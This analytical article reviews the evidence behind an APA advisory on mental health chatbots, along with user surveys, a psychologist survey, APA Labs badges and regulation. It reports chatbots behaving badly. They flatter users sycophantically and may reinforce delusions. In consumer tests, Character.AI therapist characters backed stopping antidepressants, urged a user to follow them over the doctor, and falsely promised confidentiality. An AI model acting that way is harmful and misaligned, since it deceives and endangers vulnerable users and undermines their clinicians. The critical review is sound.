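Some of the studies the APA cites as evidence of benefit are still a poor match for its claims about chatbots. It cites a 2022 review by Lim and colleagues that appeared before ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most reviews had looked at chatbots that follow rules or retrieve prepared answers. As evidence of improved relationships, the APA cites a 2016 trial by Doss and colleagues of OurRelationship, which is a web-based program for couples rather than a chatbot. Brian Doss also sits on the advisory's expert panel, which does not make the trial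 wrong but may explain why the APA included it.

Another panelist, Patricia Arean, co-authored a pilot study of Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Two of the four authors work for Slingshot. The pilot had 305 users and no comparison group, so it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the improvement that many people make with time. The waitlist group in the Therabot trial shows how large that improvement can be.

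#### What users report

Wright gave the FDA more favorable numbers. According to her slides, 63.4% of users reported better mental health from talking to language models and 9.0% encountered harmful responses. Both figures come from Rousmaniere and colleagues, whom the APA cites in the advisory only for how people use chatbots.

The slides don't describe those users. In February 2025, the researchers recruited 499 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All reported an ongoing mental health condition and had already used a language model. About 243 had used one for psychological support, and the two percentages describe that group. People who had found chatbots useless were less likely to be in it. A nonprofit training program for therapists and a related counseling center paid for the survey.

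The 9.0% is about 22 people. Of these, 12 said a response was factually wrong and 10 said it was dismissive. Four people said the model had encouraged harmful behavior. Rousmaniere and colleagues describe this as less than 1%, which is true of the whole sample of 499, but those four are 1.6% of the people who had used a model for support.

Verasight's *People often describe their mental-health conversations with AI as beneficial* (2025) reports similar answers from a September 2025 poll, in which 55% of 353 respondents called the experience beneficial and 9% harmful. Users can say whether they felt better, but not how they would have felt without the chatbot. Flattery makes this worse, because a chatbot that always agrees may be pleasant to use without helping. The APA calls this "illusory effectiveness". It had good reason not to present the 63.4% as evidence that chatbots work, but including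 the 9.0% would have given readers a rough idea of how often users notice a bad response.

### Whether chatbots cause harm

The APA says that using chatbots and wellness apps for mental health "can have unintended effects and even harm mental health". The three sources it cites for this are indirect. One, by Neal and colleagues, is about the limitations of a technical standard for health apps. The others, by Dehbozorgi and colleagues and Kolding and colleagues, are reviews of AI in mental health care, and the APA also cites both to show that good trials are lacking. That lack makes it hard to show harm as well as benefit.

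#### Unsafe answers

The APA has better evidence that chatbots respond badly. It cites Moore and colleagues' *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) and Iftikhar and colleagues' *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025). Both papers judge language models by the standards of good clinical practice, not by what happened to users. This is the right kind of evidence for the APA's main recommendation, because a counselor who stigmatizes patients is unfit for the job even if nobody has counted how many got worse.

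Results like these also differ between models and go out of date. In a study of general medical advice, not therapy, 16 physicians rated 888 answers from four AI systems, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). They judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, against 43.2% of Llama's. They rated 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, against 13.5% of those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. One model's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to chatbots in general, and each new model needs its own test.

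#### Delusions and sycophancy

The APA's warning about delusions relies heavily on one preprint by Dohnány and colleagues, *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which accounts for five of the advisory's 78 references. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, and *Technological folie à deux* argues that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can form a similar loop.

Suppose a woman suspects that her neighbors are watching her. She asks a chatbot, which treats the suspicion as reasonable. She comes back more certain and with more details, which become context for the chatbot's next reply. The chatbot is available all night and will keep discussing the subject. If she also stops seeing friends who would disagree with her, the chatbot's agreement becomes the main response she gets. The APA calls this a "single-person echo chamber".

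The mechanism is plausible, and experiments support part of it. Rathje and colleagues, whom the APA also cites, found that sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more overconfident. But becoming surer of an opinion is very different from developing a psychotic delusion. The argument also doesn't establish how often the loop occurs, or whether it creates delusions or mostly worsens existing ones. Morrin and colleagues, whom the APA cites on this point too, are suitably tentative when they write in their subtitle that everyday AI "might be fuelling psychosis".

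#### Dependence

The evidence on dependence is mixed. The APA cites Maples and colleagues' *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024) for the claim that chatbots can foster unhealthy dependence. As the title suggests, the paper is about a possible benefit, so it is odd support. Lonely students who turn to a chatbot may be at risk of depending on it, but the APA should have said that this is an inference.

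The reference next to it, Laestadius and colleagues (2022), fits much better. It examines mental health harms from emotional dependence on the chatbot Replika. The study was qualitative, so it can describe what dependence is like but not how many users develop it. Replika is also designed for companionship, so the findings may not apply to someone who occasionally asks ChatGPT for advice.

The APA has no direct evidence for its warnings about some groups. It cites Haciomeroglu's 2020 study of OCD itself for the warning about reassurance-seeking in people with the disorder. It cites federal material on children's mental health and access to rural health care for the warning that rural and low-income communities face a higher risk of dependence. Both warnings are sensible guesses based on what psychologists already know, and they would be easy to test.

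#### Cases and rates

Lawsuits and news reports are the most alarming evidence. The three families who sued Character.AI in 2024 described serious harm to their children, and others have reported delusions or suicidal crises after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are a good reason to investigate, and chat logs can show that a chatbot encouraged something dangerous. But the claims in a lawsuit are allegations, and a collection of cases can't establish how common such harm is.

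The size of the user base makes cases hard to interpret. If ChatGPT caused a crisis in one in 100,000 of its 700 million weekly users, 7,000 people would be affected, too many to dismiss even though the risk to each user would be small. But many users would have had a crisis anyway, and some of them would have told a chatbot about it first. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots.

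Reviews published in 2026 have not filled this gap. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, describes one that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms and self-harm, but also to possible short-term reductions in loneliness. In a broader review in August, Diel and colleagues covered 119 papers and identified 22 types of harm. According to SmarterArticles, they called the conceptual work on harms speculative and said that the occurrence and impact of sycophancy, bias and fabricated information remain unclear.

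### "Not shown safe" and "shown harmful"

The APA establishes that general-purpose chatbots have not been tested well enough to rule out serious harm, which is different from showing that they leave people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Later trials have not changed that. Kuta and colleagues, for example, reported no safety incidents, but only 60 people in their trial used ChatGPT, so they would more likely than not have missed a harm that affected one user in 100. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, which left out many of the people the APA worries about most.

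The APA shows that chatbots can give dangerous answers and offers a reasonable explanation of how those answers could make a vulnerable person worse. It does not establish that chatbots harm their users on average, or how often they do serious harm. The evidence is enough to justify telling people not to replace a therapist with ChatGPT, since the burden of proof should fall on the replacement, but it does not establish whether someone with no therapist would be worse off using ChatGPT carefully than getting no help.

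## How the advisory was received and what followed

Advocacy groups, app makers and clinicians largely accept the American Psychological Association's main point, that a chatbot should not replace a therapist. They disagree more about what to offer people who have no therapist, and about how governments should regulate the products.

### Advocacy groups

The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, published soon afterward, called the advisory "one of the clearest statements yet" on how AI tools affect mental health. The foundation, a nonprofit that works on young people's mental health, also took some blunter positions. It considers AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend, partner or therapist) too risky for minors, and it wants chatbots to remind people repeatedly during a conversation that they are not talking to a human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo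 would first want evidence about when such reminders help.

Two consumer groups quoted the advisory and then tested some of the products it warns about. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) posed as a user with mental health concerns and held an open-ended chat with each of five popular Character.AI characters that present themselves as therapists or psychiatrists. At first the characters discouraged risky steps such as stopping medication abruptly. Later, two of them supported the user in coming off antidepressants under the characters' supervision and wrote personalized plans for doing it. One of the two encouraged the user to follow its instructions over the doctor's.

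All five characters also claimed the conversations were confidential. One wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Under its own policies, Character.AI may share user data with third parties.

Five conversations on one platform can't show how often this happens. Winters also works for the Consumer Federation of America, which had already asked regulators to investigate such characters in June 2025, so the testers were not neutral. But the dangerous advice came later in the conversation, so an auditor who asked each character only one question about stopping medication might have passed all five.

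### App makers and clinicians

Wysa sells a mental health chatbot, so it benefits if readers conclude that the danger lies in other companies' products. Wysa's *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy* (2026) is mostly about a survey that the APA published in June 2026, but it also discusses the advisory. Wysa accepts the warnings about diagnosis and crises but objects that for many people the choice is "between AI and no support at all". It argues that someone who lies awake worrying is using the chatbot in place of a search engine or a friend's advice, not in place of a therapist.

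Wysa makes the APA's warning sound narrower than it is. The company criticizes "generic" chatbots and says that tools built with clinical oversight are more likely to behave ethically. That may be true, but the APA also told people not to rely on wellness apps for treatment, and those include products like Wysa's.

Some clinical guidance assumes that people will use chatbots anyway. Physicians Postgraduate Press, which publishes *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, tells clinicians to recommend chatbots only as adjuncts for low-risk self-management. At the National Academy of Medicine's January panel, the Columbia psychiatrist Ragy Girgis said he tells colleagues to assume that any patient, especially a young one, is talking to a chatbot.

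Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* offers students "AI Harm Reduction Tips". Harm reduction is the public health practice of making a risky habit safer without insisting that people quit. The university advises against using AI for emotional support but accepts it for "general guidance one might typically seek from a friend", though a lonely student might not be able to tell the two apart.

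This is general guidance and not criticism of the advisory, and it is close to what the APA itself recommends.

### The survey of psychologists

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists about their patients' use of AI. According to Scientific American, as many as 77% had patients who used AI. Some of the survey's other percentages cover only psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, rather than all respondents.

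| Whom the percentage describes | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Patients used AI to diagnose themselves | 39% |
| All respondents | Patients used AI as an additional mental health professional | 35% |
| All respondents | They were comfortable with some patients using chatbots | 54% |
| All respondents | They had concerns about certain patients using chatbots | 93% |
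| All respondents | They were optimistic that chatbots will help when no professional is available | 40% |
| Those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots | Patients felt supported or validated | 68% |
| Those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots | Patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills | 41% |
| Those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots | Patients were becoming dependent | 36% |
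| Those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots | Patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions | 15% |

The last two figures cover only psychologists whose patients used AI, but Wysa repeats them as if they described all psychologists. No more than 77% of respondents had such patients, so at most about 28% of all respondents reported dependence among their patients and at most about 12% reported delusions.

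None of these figures is a share of patients. If every psychologist saw 40 patients, and 35% of psychologists had exactly one who used AI as an extra therapist, fewer than 1% of patients would be using it that way. The real share could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the survey, which also leaves out people who use a chatbot but don't see a psychologist.

The response rate is another weakness. According to its press release, the APA invited more than 22,000 psychologists and 6.3% completed the survey. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) puts the number invited at more than 19,700, which fits the 6.3% better. The rate is low on either figure, and psychologists with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also could not know whether a chatbot had caused a patient's delusions or the patient had brought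 them to the chatbot.

The survey is better evidence of what these psychologists think. Most were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, so their views were closer to the advisory, which accepts chatbots as a supplement to care, than to outright opposition.

### The June 2026 guide

Along with the survey, the APA published a guide to using AI-generated advice, written with an expert group that Prinstein led. According to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, the APA accepts using AI to organize thoughts, explore evidence-based coping strategies and prepare for appointments. Wysa also lists breathing exercises and general information about stress. The APA advises against relying on AI to diagnose a condition, interpret a psychological assessment, make a major life decision or get through a crisis.

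The guide also suggests that users ask for strategies from research-backed therapies or tell the chatbot to challenge their thinking. The man with social anxiety who skipped a party might ask what he could have gained by going, instead of whether he was right to stay home.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts research and audits for Congress, covered sycophancy in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health. According to GAO, there is no universal way to turn off sycophancy. Users can change their settings and prompts, but companies also have to change how they instruct and reward their models.

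epocrates calls the guide the field's first attempt to give patients usable rules instead of blanket warnings. That is unfair to the advisory, which had already given the public practical advice. What the guide adds is a clearer list of acceptable uses.

### People who have no therapist

That list partly addresses Wysa's objection, because a person on a waiting list can do a breathing exercise or learn about a coping strategy without a clinician. But the APA also tells users to verify mental health information with a health care practitioner, which is hard for someone who can't get an appointment.

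Wysa is right that for many people the alternative to a chatbot is no care, and critics of chatbots don't deny the shortage of providers. Hengesbach and Winters cite one expert's estimate of 1,600 people with anxiety or depression for every available provider, but they think that rushing chatbots into the gap may do more harm than good. The Jed Foundation and the APA reply that enthusiasm for technology must not distract from fixing the care system.

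Wysa concludes that "responsible AI" appears to be better than no support, but it offers no trial evidence for this. Existing trials mostly found modest benefits over waiting and reported little about safety. They are reasonable evidence for low-risk uses but poor evidence for relying on a chatbot in a crisis.

Helping someone find a person to talk to may be a safer role for chatbots. The National Academy of Medicine reports that ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly when users say they are in distress and point them to reliable resources. But it says that chatbots do not consistently recognize crises, so a user who hints at suicide may never see those resources.

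### The badge program and the APA's own interests

In August 2025, APA Labs, a unit of the APA's companion organization, launched its Digital Badge Program to evaluate mental health technology, according to Fierce Healthcare's *APA launches resource library for trusted digital mental health tools*. The program was not a response to the advisory, which came out three months later.

According to APA Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ's)*, a company volunteers its product for the program and pays a fee. Evaluators check the product in six areas, including evidence, safety and privacy. To earn a bronze, silver or gold badge in an area, the product must meet 90% of the criteria that apply and every mandatory one. The lowest of the six results becomes the overall badge.

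APA Labs keeps a public library of the products that pass. It opened with six tools, including two from Calm, the maker of a meditation app. Calm's chief clinical officer praised the program for "providing a trusted framework", though the company has an obvious interest in praising it because it displays the badge.

Tanya Carlson, the program's managing director, told Spichak (2026) in *Evaluating the Evidence Base for New Mental Health Tech With APA Labs* that she didn't believe any applicant had ultimately failed to earn a badge. She considers it a success when companies learn where their products fall short and fix the problems. Users benefit if those faults are real. But if every applicant eventually passes, shoppers need to check the badge's level, not just whether a product has one. The program also does nothing about general-purpose chatbots whose makers never apply.

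Carlson said the badge is neither an endorsement nor a certification, but many users will probably see the APA's name and take it as approval. That impression would conflict with what Arthur Evans told Scientific American in June, when he said he saw nothing on the market with the expertise and safety that mental health support requires.

#### Does the APA's interest affect its advice?

A skeptical reader could see the advisory as a profession protecting its market. The APA represents psychologists, who could lose work if people switched to chatbots. In the advisory, it tells people to see professionals and asks policymakers to train more of them.

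The badge program complicates that suspicion, because fees from technology companies also give the APA's companion organization a financial interest in the success of the app market. APA Labs says any surplus goes toward "advancing the interests and impact of psychology and psychologists".

A better reply is that organizations with no therapists to protect agree with the main recommendation. GAO says that even purpose-built chatbots can't replace qualified providers, and the two consumer groups warn against using chatbots as therapists. But GAO relies on experts, who may include psychologists, so its agreement isn't fully independent.

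Professional interest is a poor explanation for telling a suicidal person not to rely on Character.AI. It is a more plausible influence on the advice to treat even a mindfulness app as a supplement to professional care, where the risk is low and the evidence is thin. This is a reason to examine that advice more closely, though it doesn't prove bias.

### Intended use or actual use

The APA wants standards that apply regardless of a product's stated purpose, and The Jed Foundation agrees: "Regulation must follow function, not just marketing."

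In tests on Character.AI, Hengesbach and Winters easily found chatbots that give medical advice, although the company's terms forbid users from creating them. A regulator who relied on the terms would badly misjudge what happens on the platform. FDA review depends largely on a maker's claims about its product, which puts companies that openly state a medical purpose at a disadvantage.

Regulating chatbots by how people actually use them is also difficult, because people use ChatGPT for nearly everything, and it would make little sense for the FDA to review the whole product as a medical device every time OpenAI updates it. A more workable rule would cover only the mental health function, requiring any chatbot that gives mental health advice to pass certain safety tests, whatever else it does.

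Psychiatrists also want more oversight. The American Psychiatric Association (2026), a separate body also known as the APA, reported that 77% of the members who answered its survey support FDA clearance for AI therapy apps and 86% support evidence-based standards. More than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada responded in January 2026, according to its summary. The questions were about mental health apps, so the answers don't establish what should be done about ChatGPT.

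Even APA Labs has this problem to some extent, because it decides how closely to examine a product partly by its "declared features". Evaluators do then check that the product works as its maker describes.

### Whether federal regulation is realistic

The APA prefers federal legislation, but the National Academy of Medicine's January panel, which included Wright, doubted that federal rules could keep up with the technology. The academy cautions that the views in the account do not reflect a group consensus, so Wright may not share that doubt.

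John Torous, a psychiatrist on the panel, expected "less top-down regulation" and suggested building tests from the bottom up. Volunteers could simulate a dangerous conversation and see how quickly the chatbot changes course. The academy also suggests that a new organization could develop shared safety protocols. Both would produce useful information without forcing a company to fix a chatbot that did badly.

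The panel's doubt applies to some rules more than others. A standard for how a chatbot should respond to delusions might need frequent revision as models change, but a ban on claiming to be a licensed psychologist would not, because the claim is false whichever model produces it. Congress could pass the ban without solving the harder problem of how chatbots should respond to delusions.

The Jed Foundation wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. It was worried about proposals to limit that freedom. Its approach depends less on Congress getting everything right, though companies would have to follow different rules in different states.

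### The situation in late 2026

As of November 2026, the FDA had still not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO. Two companies have advertised that their chatbots received an FDA designation that allows faster review, but GAO notes that the designation does not guarantee authorization.

The FDA advisory committee meeting that Wright addressed in November 2025 has had few public results. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, found no new guidance and no second meeting as of 29 September. Moen writes for Veisund, which sells an app, but GAO confirms the central point about authorization. Moen also notes that in July the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription digital therapeutic for some symptoms of schizophrenia. Motivista is not conversational AI, so its clearance shows only that narrower software can be cleared.

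Many of the APA's requests were still proposals in Congress in August. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, described options including prompts to take breaks, limits on the use of personal data, disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and funding for long-term studies. The American Medical Association has also called on Congress to act, after a RAND survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 found that 19.2% had asked chatbots for mental health advice, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026).

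States have moved faster, introducing around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacting 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). The division attributes this activity to growing chatbot use, not to the APA. Its count covers chatbot laws in general, so it does not show how many states forbid chatbots from posing as therapists.

Courts may also decide whether existing state laws apply to mental health advice from chatbots. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. If the claim succeeds, a company could be liable for such advice even if it never marketed its chatbot as a therapist.

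Some developers added safeguards after reports linked their chatbots to self-harm. According to GAO, experts doubt whether all of these safeguards work or can keep up with the technology. Hengesbach and Winters call Character.AI's changes "too little, too late". OpenAI's results for its safety summaries look better, but they come from the company's own tests, and the APA had asked for independent ones.
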